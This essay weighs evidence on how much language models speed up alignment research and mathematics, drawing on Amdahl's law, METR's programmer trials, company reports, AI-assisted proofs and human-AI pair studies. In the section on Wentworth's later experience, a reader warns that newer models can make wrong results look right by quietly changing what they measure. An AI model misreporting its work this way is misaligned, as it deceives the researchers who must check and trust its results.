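If a researcher spends 28 days of a month finding the right experiment and two days coding it, a perfect coding tool saves her only those two days. To become five times faster, she would also have to find the experiment in six days. One respondent to the 2022 survey spent 70 to 75% of the time on coding and debugging. Making both instant would make that respondent's work 3.3 to 4 times as fast overall. The same tool can therefore greatly speed up empirical alignment research and hardly affect conceptual work.

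One commenter on the cyborgism proposal objected that, under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that can't be sped up limits the overall gain. A hundred people can prepare a cake very quickly, but it still has to bake for half an hour. In a cyborg, the human is the part that can't be sped up. The commenter would be very surprised if cyborgism raised the rate of research by even 50%, and expected autonomous agents to do better. A 50% gain requires cutting working time by a third, so the forecast still leaves room for a tool that saves substantial time. A defender of the proposal agreed that agents would eventually do better, but thought nobody knew how much people steering models could achieve before then.

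Speeding up one step of a team's work may not increase its output. Suppose an analyst, a programmer and a tester each spend one day on every task, and the programmer becomes five times as fast. Each task is finished a little sooner, but the team still completes only one a day, because the analyst can't supply them any faster. A group with one senior researcher who chooses experiments and several engineers who code them has the same problem. Hiring additional senior researchers may not solve it, because, according to one argument in the field, skilled newcomers pursue their own directions and so barely speed up anyone else's programme.

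### When trying things replaces thinking

Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps working the same way. But she spent 28 days choosing an experiment partly because a bad choice would have wasted a lot of coding time. If coding takes an hour, she can run experiments that she previously had to rule out by reasoning.

Suppose each experiment she could try without much thought has a 5% chance of being the one she needs, so she needs 20 attempts on average. If each takes two days to code and a quarter of a day to run and read, trial and error takes 45 days, and she is better off thinking for 28 days first. With instant coding, trial and error takes 5 days, which makes her project about six times as fast, compared with the 1.07 times the formula predicted. The gain depends heavily on how quickly she can judge a result. If running and reading each experiment takes a whole day, trial and error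 takes 20 days and the project is only about one and a half times as fast.

Language models already run some machine-learning experiments. Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, mentions that a Gemini model was running experiments for him while he wrote the essay, working from a basic description of what he wanted. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reports the view that brute force can partly replace human intuition in exploring machine-learning questions, for example by running ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a big one. He expects theory to change more slowly, because it is hard to check whether someone has left out the right details when turning a problem into mathematics.

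The reply to Amdahl's law also fails here. A researcher can generate 20 definitions of "having a goal" in a minute, but judging each may take days, so generating them quickly saves very little time.

### What Wentworth reported later

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell kept trying the models on their own work, and in 2024 they reported that the models helped them little. Several people suspected that the two were bad at using the models, so Wentworth and Lorell invited one of these sceptics to watch a model struggle with their code. He concluded that their programming problems were more complicated than his and that models were probably worse at them.

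A year later Wentworth wrote that heavy users of language models seemed to be "mostly moving backwards" while he stayed in place. By 2026 he had changed his mind about some uses. Early that year Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and running software with Claude, became good enough to do all the coding for his everyday experiments on the internals of neural networks. He called this a qualitative jump and said models had changed both what he and Lorell did and how they did it.

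This is hard to reconcile with a gain of 1.07. The most likely explanation is that Wentworth's mix of work changed. He had spent the preceding months mostly on experiments, where coding takes a much larger share of the time than it did in his 2023 example. His report doesn't establish whether the experiments are also a good way to reach his theoretical aims. If they are, the true gain is larger than Amdahl's law predicts from the old mix. If they are merely the work that the tool makes easy, he has sped up a step that was not holding him back, which is the mistake he warned builders about.

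He still found Claude's interpretations of results and suggestions for next steps mostly useless. He believed he could usually tell from the graphs and tables when the code was wrong. A reader who worked in a similar way warned that newer models are better at making a wrong result look right, for example by quietly changing what they measure. Checking results may therefore use up some of the time saved on coding.

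In replies to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question posted to the forum in March 2026, Wentworth's collaborator Lorell reported similar results for theory. Agent foundations is the part of conceptual alignment research that seeks a mathematical account of agents and their goals. Lorell tried to hand something to a model about once a day and found models most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding a known fact relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were almost always useless and produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When someone later asked whether two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, were any different, the answer was that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly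 well, but that it was too early to tell whether they were better at novel theory.

Wentworth also has a rule that excludes cyborgism. He usually avoids using a model in ways where it seems to be thinking with him or for him. He makes an exception for proofs, because it seems to him that the model tries enormous numbers of things with very little thought, and a proof assistant rejects the ones that fail.

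### A proof that nobody wants to read

Within a few months of that exchange, models helped to settle two problems for which Wentworth and Lorell had offered prizes about a year earlier. Both concern when different minds would form the same concept. Suppose two thermometers hang in one room. The room's temperature explains why their readings agree, and either reading is enough to tell it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. Lorell wanted to show that if a variable involving chance has these properties approximately, then so does one that involves no chance:

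smallest value of [I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)] ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]

X and Y are the two observations. On the right, V may be partly random. I(X;Y|V) is the information X and Y give about each other once V is known, and the next two terms are what each observation adds about V once the other is known. On the left, Γ must be a fixed function of X and Y, and H(Γ|X) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains once X is known. The claim is that the same constant C works in every case where X and Y have finitely many possible values.

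Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had a proof with C = 9, until two other researchers found an invalid step. Lorell then spent about a month getting models to write a proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The resulting proof works with C = 1,771. He found the argument too ugly to write out in prose and had not studied it closely.

A valid proof may still prove the wrong statement, for instance if the model has added an extra assumption. In this case, another researcher had already formalised the conjecture independently and without AI, and connected Lorell's proof to that version. Others then used models to bring C down to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7, while a computer calculation indicated that C must be above 2. Someone else had prompted Fable for about two weeks and spent another week trying to formalise its argument in Lean, but gave up after the model had found and repaired flaws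 dozens of times.

Grisha Pochuev, an independent researcher, solved the other problem by finding a counterexample with heavy use of a model and Lean. Wentworth found the counterexample fairly readable and valued it at $300, compared with the $500 he had offered for a proof.

Proving had been a slow step here, since the problems had stayed open for about a year despite the prizes. But people had already written the statements, and Wentworth regards that as most of the work. Lorell thought the theorem looked very useful, but one of those who worked on improving it did not consider it particularly important for the wider research programme. Understanding also came more slowly than proof. Another contributor expected to learn little about the problem from a bound of 500 if the true value was near 2, because such a proof would probably be unrelated to the real reason the result holds.

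One exchange came closer to the step that Wentworth says provers can't help with. A researcher disliked the form of Lorell's theorem and proposed a stricter one, in which the deterministic variable has to explain the link between X and Y at least as well as V does. Someone who said the mathematics was over their head posted a counterexample from Claude. In it, X is a coin toss, Y is an unreliable copy of X, and V shows the result of the toss with probability λ and is otherwise blank. For any deterministic variable that meets the stricter condition, the remaining terms are at least 1 ÷ λ times as large as they are for V, and this ratio grows without limit as λ shrinks.

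Claude added that the stricter version only narrowly fails, because allowing a small fixed amount of slack removes the counterexample, and it suggested a variant that might hold. In 2023 Wentworth had complained that a prover can't show how close a definition is to one that works, and Claude's reply provided some of that information. The researcher accepted the counterexample but was already studying a weaker version, so the model may have saved little time.

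### Formalisation and understanding

By the summer of 2026, models could settle well-known open problems. In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, Roytburg (2026) reported that a model had resolved a question open since 1939 and that the result had been verified by the next morning. As proofs take less work, theorists spend a larger share of their time deciding what to prove.

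Africa made the same distinction in a forecast that March. He expected AI to take over nearly all clearly specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, and thought formalisation was already the main bottleneck. Three of the five research agendas he considered still lacked the right precise questions. To study a model's "persona", for example, researchers must first decide whether to treat it as a stable pattern of behaviour over time, a hidden factor or a cluster of internal activity. He expected a model that suggests and criticises formalisations to make this work perhaps twice as fast, with no larger change for at least 18 months. At that rate, the 30-day project would go 2.1 times as fast even if coding were instant. The forecast is an informed guess, and Africa called the numerical evidence on formalisation thin.

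Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation, is betting on a larger effect. It invests heavily in automating theoretical and empirical alignment work, and holds that theory makes more automation possible because a principled approach gives better ways to filter research directions. Lorell described his month with Lean as roughly what Resolution does. The argument is plausible where a theory lets people settle the choice between two directions by proof, but it is less informative about how researchers get such a theory.

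In August 2026, Pixton estimated that language models sped up his mathematics by no more than about 15%. They had made coding and literature searches much faster, but he had never spent much time on either. His progress is limited by his own understanding, which depends mostly on how long he has thought about a problem, alone or with other mathematicians. In many of his problems, he is looking for a good formula or a useful description, and he finds models worse at this than at proving or disproving a given statement.

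He does find models good at catching simple mistakes in his reasoning, and writing out a question often clears up his confusion before he sends it. He once asked for a proof by a particular method and got an answer with four main steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed. The other three rested on plausible claims with sketchy or wrong justifications, and he spent a few days trying to repair them before replacing them with a better argument of his own. He concluded that he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

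## How much faster do language models make research?

Pixton's 15% is one mathematician's estimate of his own work, and people can misjudge even whether a tool helps them. The most reliable measurements come from software development, where researchers have run randomised trials and can count what programmers produce. These measurements apply most directly to empirical alignment research, because people who run experiments spend much of their time on code.

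### Two trials with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 programmers complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). On average, the programmers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

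Each programmer listed tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

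A tool that people can ignore should slow them down only if they misjudge when it helps. The screen recordings fit this explanation. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. They also knew their projects very well, including unwritten rules that the model had no access to. The trial was too small to test each of these causes separately. If these are the causes, someone starting a small new project could still gain a lot from the same tools.

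METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial (interval −38% to +9%), and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

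Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each, with or without AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours each with it. AI reduces her total from 80 hours to 44. If she leaves the last two tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no gain.

The experiment had other problems. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks that programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and tried to allow for the missing tasks and people. Even with assumptions chosen to favour large gains, it estimated a speed-up of 20%.

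### More code, and a smaller rise in finished software

When nearly everyone in a company uses AI, it is hard to find people for a trial, but researchers can still study records of what its programmers submitted. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this for 802 programmers at a software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the shared code.

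Active programmers submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using the tools, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

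The later growth might come from practice, but better models also came out in those months, and productive people may use the tools more. Two stricter methods compared programmers only with people who had not yet started using the tools. These gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

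The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the programmers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking.

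Programmers did not have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though slower damage could go unnoticed. Other companies may have fared worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, cites records from the company Faros on 22,000 developers, whose review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than their individual output. A laboratory could likewise produce more research results by checking each one less, and this would look like progress if measured by the number of experiments.

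A pull request is still only a step toward published software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from first edits to published software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for autocompletion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

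| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what arrives from the previous stage and the human effort that completes it, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, and both equal 1 before AI, then

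output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is the limit however much code is added. This is a smoother version of Amdahl's law because the slow step limits the others but isn't completely separate from them.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study is also limited because developers chose when to adopt the tools, the data cover little of the software that companies keep private, and counting releases misses any increase in what each one contains.

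### What AI companies report about their own work

The largest figures come from the companies that make the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Claude Code's release in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware.

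The share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of speed. If Claude writes four lines for every line an engineer writes, its share is 80%, whether the total number of lines has grown fivefold or not at all.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests one reason is that models have reduced the effort of coding more than that of other work, so people use more code. Someone who did everything several times faster without AI would still write less code than a normal engineer with AI, because she would spend her extra time on other things.

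In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, but thinks it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

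Since September 2026 Anthropic has also published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how independently Claude does different parts of the company's AI research and development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and it either led or did large parts of the task in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked without people. The company based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

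The index measures who does the work and cannot be converted directly into a speedup. Even if the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26% of staff time and now took none, research overall would be only 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks could increase the speedup, but the time people spend supervising would reduce it.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

The programmers in the 2025 trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They misjudged how much AI changed those times, which they had never been able to observe because a programmer does each task only once. Using the tools for weeks barely changed their belief. They predicted a time saving of 24% beforehand and estimated 20% afterwards.

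Some also said that working with AI took less effort. People may well remember a task as shorter if it tired them less, although the trial did not establish how much this contributed.

The answer also depends on whether speed or value is measured. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics. It asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

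Suppose a researcher's usual work takes 40 hours a week, and AI reduces this to 32. She uses the other 8 hours to have a model build interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. If someone asks how long this week's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully answer 120 hours, or three times as long. But AI has made her usual work only 1.25 times as fast. If the charts are worth as much to her as 12 hours of her usual work, she has produced 1.3 times as much value as in a week without AI.

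Anthropic gives an example of such extra work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have been done, so they did not save the company four years of work.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that they corrected for the error found in its first trial, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less well. The survey's very high answers look doubtful too. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

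Surveys also attract people who like the tools. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, though far more of its own contacts did. Companies still rely on surveys. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes.

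### How the figures fit together

Because the tools improved greatly, the same programmer could have been slower with AI on a familiar project in spring 2025, have submitted 50% more changes a year later, and now be writing eight times as much code. The setting also matters. At the company with the doubling target, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. METR's first trial used only large, mature projects, while earlier experiments that found people 21 to 56% faster used small, self-contained exercises.

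The rest of the difference comes mostly from what people count. For agents that work alongside a programmer, Demirer and colleagues estimate 8.4 times as many lines of code but only 1.2 times as many releases. Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines is close to their figure for lines, so it is compatible with a much smaller gain in finished work, and Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. Its gain may not have been small, though, since its staff had stronger models and more practice than most developers on GitHub.

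For research that is mostly programming, these results make a gain of about 1.2 to 2 times in useful output by spring 2026 more believable than a gain of 4 or 8 times. This is a judgement based on different kinds of evidence, each with its own bias, and the outside measurements don't cover the models released since then. The results provide very little evidence about conceptual work, which has no equivalent of a pull request.

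### Measuring alignment research itself

None of these trials or company studies measured alignment research. The closest group with a separate figure is METR's staff, who evaluate AI systems and estimated the figure themselves. Anthropic's poll covered its research teams as a whole.

Some evidence on research output comes from other fields, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which the 20% who had adopted coding agents posted more working papers than the rest. But researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents, and they may have posted more papers even before adopting them.

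A trial with alignment researchers would have to avoid what went wrong in METR's second one. METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. It also considers having each participant use AI for all tasks or for none, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. The drawback is that even more enthusiasts might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. If each researcher instead works for one period with AI and one without, the organisers can compare her with herself. Such a trial could run as follows:

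1. Researchers with at least six months' experience of using language models each describe two projects of similar difficulty.
2. A random draw decides which project they do with AI and which they do first. They may change direction during a project, since AI may affect which questions they pursue.
3. They get two weeks for the project with AI. For the other, a second draw gives them two, three, four or six weeks.
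4. Senior researchers read both reports, edited into a uniform style, and choose the more valuable one without knowing which involved AI.
5. The organisers pay well for completing both periods, and count unfinished projects as results.

The speed-up is the time researchers need without AI divided by the time they need with it to produce reports that judges choose equally often. If four weeks without AI produce work as good as two weeks with it, AI has made the researchers twice as fast. This measure doesn't depend on counting lines of code or papers, and it includes the time researchers spend checking the model's output. Participants would also estimate their own speed-up, and comparing their estimates with the measured speed-up would show how much to correct the answers in cheaper surveys.

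The main obstacle is the number of researchers the trial would need. If both periods last two weeks and judges prefer the work done with AI 65% of the time, the trial would need about 85 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If judges prefer it only 55% of the time, the trial would need about 780. A trial small enough for the field to run could therefore easily fail to detect a gain as small as Pixton's.

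Conceptual work would need its own analysis, with at least two judges for each pair of reports. If the judges agreed barely more often than chance, the trial could not measure a speed-up in conceptual work. The organisers could ask the judges again a year later, when it might be clearer whether other researchers had been able to use the definitions and arguments.

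## Do the tools make researchers more capable or only faster?

A researcher who finishes the same study in half the time has become faster. Testing whether she has also become more capable means comparing the results she gets using a language model with the model's results alone, and with what she can later do on her own. Suppose she scores 30 out of 100 on a set of hard problems, the model scores 45, and the two together score 50. If she scores above 30 on similar problems a month later without the model, that would suggest her own ability has improved.

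| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the person | 50 − 30 | 20 |
| Gain over the model | 50 − 45 | 5 |
| Lasting gain | 33 (her later score alone) − 36 (her score after a month of practice without the model) | −3 |

With these invented scores, she gets 20 more points with the model than without it, but the model would have gotten 15 of those points without her. She has also learned less than she would have from ordinary practice, and she may not notice because her own score rose from 30 to 33.

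Someone who scores higher with a model than alone may only be working faster. If she scored 50 with the model in two hours and could have scored 50 alone in six, the model has made her three times as fast. An experiment with a fixed time limit can't show whether the model made her more capable or only faster.

Cyborgism's hope for new kinds of thought requires a gain over both partners, since otherwise one of them could have done the thinking alone.

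### Pairs usually beat the person and lose to the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from more than 100 experimental studies, most of them with AI systems older than today's language models. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference by the spread of individual scores. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the measure is

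g = (average score of pairs − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

People working with AI did better on average than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

Language models might have changed this, since people can question them and ask for another attempt. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, interval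 −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair's score is higher than about 70% of the scores of people working alone, but only about 36% of the better partner's scores.

A small calculation shows how a pair can end up between its two members. Suppose a person answers 60% of questions correctly, a model answers 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 48% of the questions, and exactly one is right on another 44%. If the person picks the right answer in a share q of those contested cases, then

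pair's score = 0.48 + 0.44 × q

Someone who picks between the two answers at random gets 70%, which is better than working alone but worse than always accepting the model's answer. To beat the model, the person has to choose correctly in more than 73% of the cases where the two disagree. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, that threshold rises to 93%. So as models improve, a person whose judgement stays the same can go from improving the results to making them worse.

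The calculation also suggests why dividing the work might help. A person who handles the parts she does better, and leaves the rest to the model, doesn't have to choose between two answers to the same question. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains, over both the person alone and the better of the person or AI alone, in experiments where people and AI divided the work. They call this comparison exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

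The loss against the better partner comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. The results also vary widely between experiments. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. The average is good evidence that synergy is not automatic, but it is a poor guide to what a specialist can do with a model over several months.

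### Who contributed what to the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have written accounts of using models on open problems, which is closer to research. These accounts have no control group, but several describe in detail what the mathematician and the model each contributed.

*The stability conjecture for the Bernoulli problem in dimension four* (2026) reports that language models sped up the work but, to the mathematicians' surprise, produced no new mathematical insight. The mathematicians designed every statement and proof strategy themselves. They had worked for over a year without AI, had a 30-page draft with a preliminary strategy, and expected to need at least another year. They then used language models to write, criticise and revise the details, and finished in three to four months, which they call a threefold acceleration. Including the first year, the whole project took about 16 months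 instead of at least 24, so it was about one and a half times as fast.

In other projects, neither the researchers nor the AI seem to have been enough alone. One project concerned a conjecture about a string of random bits. Under the conjecture, a noisy copy of the string reveals at least as much about the value of a single bit as about any other yes-or-no fact about the string. According to *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong provided the overall strategy, which reduced the conjecture to an optimisation problem in 14 variables. An AI system then led the splitting of the possible cases into regions and developed new theoretical ideas for dealing with them. It sometimes needed people to tell it which estimates were missing, but it completed one major extension without human input. The proof assistant Lean accepted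 the complete proof, and the team calls both its own contribution and the AI's critical.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google workbench that starts by asking which question the user wants to settle, as Demski wanted an assistant to do. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it on Problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The system proposed a clever strategy whose proof had a gap, and Lackenby saw how to fill it.

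In a third kind of project, the model produced the mathematical ideas while a person directed and checked the work. For *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), Claude produced the ideas, the proofs and the code for checking them. The human author chose the problems, decided when to give up on one, ran the computations and caught many errors. People contributed even less to the proof for Erdős Problem 728. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and a system called Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, which a mathematician then turned into an argument that people can read.

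The most extreme example is the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) calls it the first famous open problem, at least in his field, that AI solved without human intervention after it was given the question. The model's proof was valid, and mathematicians at OpenAI and elsewhere then improved it considerably.

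Such accounts make it hard to tell how much better the researcher and the tool did together than either would have done alone. Bolzano is an open-source system for mathematical research. *Bolzano* (2026) grades each result as mainly human, collaborative or essentially autonomous, but cautions that the contributions are hard to separate because choosing the right problem is already a real contribution. In one case, a researcher asked a question, received a proof, and suggested keeping its structure but changing the analysis. Bolzano did nearly all the rest. Without that suggestion, the system might have produced a weaker result, or it might have reached the same one on another attempt.

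Some experts in these projects probably reached results they would not have reached alone in any reasonable time. It is less certain that an expert working with a model will keep outperforming the model alone. Lackenby filled a gap that the early 2026 system had left, and a stronger model might leave no gap. None of these accounts measured whether the mathematicians became better at solving problems by themselves. The work also suited models unusually well, because a proof, unlike a definition in conceptual alignment research, is either valid or not.

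### Are the model's ideas original?

When an idea can't be checked immediately, a researcher has to rely on her impression of it. In earlier work, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happened when people carried out such ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly gave each of 43 researchers an idea about language technology, written either by an expert or by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

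| Average overall score out of 10 | Idea only | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Experts' ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The model's ideas lost significantly more than the experts' did. The final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, because there were only 24 ideas from the model and 19 from experts.

Ideas' scores before the experiments were mostly weakly related to their scores afterwards, and for the model's ideas, the relation was moderately negative on excitement. This matters more than the previous result for someone who works by selecting ideas, because reading more of them helps little if the person's ratings are barely related to true quality. The same applies to selecting among Loom's continuations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may well have better ideas, but it is still hard to judge an idea before anyone has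 tried it.

When models depart from human approaches, they also tend to do so in similar ways. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had language models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only earlier results from the same system, and compared which results each proof relied on. Two AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as much as an AI proof resembled Euclid's, and this held across different models. AI proofs were more likely to differ from Euclid's for propositions with more complex proofs. So a mathematician can get a route that people didn't take, which adds to her own thinking, but she and her colleagues may get much the same route even if they ask several models.

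A whole field could narrow in this way even while every researcher in it gained. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI methods published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. To measure the range of topics, they placed each paper in a space where similar papers lie close together, then compared how wide an area samples of papers with and without AI covered. The samples that used AI covered 4.63% less. Later papers that built on AI research also engaged with one another 22% less.

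Most of this work used older machine learning, for example to classify images, rather than language models. Productive scientists may also have adopted AI sooner, although the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. Their most plausible explanation for the narrowing was that AI use concentrates where data are plentiful. If the same happened in alignment, researchers would move towards questions with benchmarks and away from conceptual ones. Anyone who thinks the conceptual questions are holding the field back would consider that a loss, even if each researcher produced more.

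### What remains when the tool is gone

Some philosophers would object to measuring a lasting gain at all. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga believed the museum was at that address before she recalled it, Otto believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does the same job as her memory. More generally, they argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside.

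On this view, testing a researcher without her language model is like removing part of her brain and reporting that she does worse. We don't judge mathematicians by what they can do without paper. The test also doesn't measure what she can do unaided, because she still has search engines, a text editor and the habit of writing.

One reply is that a language model meets only one of Clark and Chalmers's own conditions. Otto always carries his notebook, consults it easily, trusts it automatically, and agreed with each entry when he wrote it. A careful researcher can consult a language model easily, but a company can withdraw or change it, she doesn't trust its answers automatically, and she hasn't already considered most of what it writes. A search program for her own notes fits the conditions much better. A model that offers new arguments is more like a colleague, and people don't usually count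 a colleague's abilities as their own.

Even if the model is part of her mind, it still matters how well the rest of her mind can catch the model's mistakes. A low score without the model is therefore a fair measure of what she has learned and how much she could check, though not of what she can achieve at work.

The evidence so far is discouraging. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani et al. (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. An ordinary chat version raised their practice grades by 48%, and a version designed to protect learning raised them by 127%. When the pupils later worked without GPT-4, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had access. The protective version largely avoided this harm, but pupils who had used it did not show a gain similar to the one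 they had made in practice.

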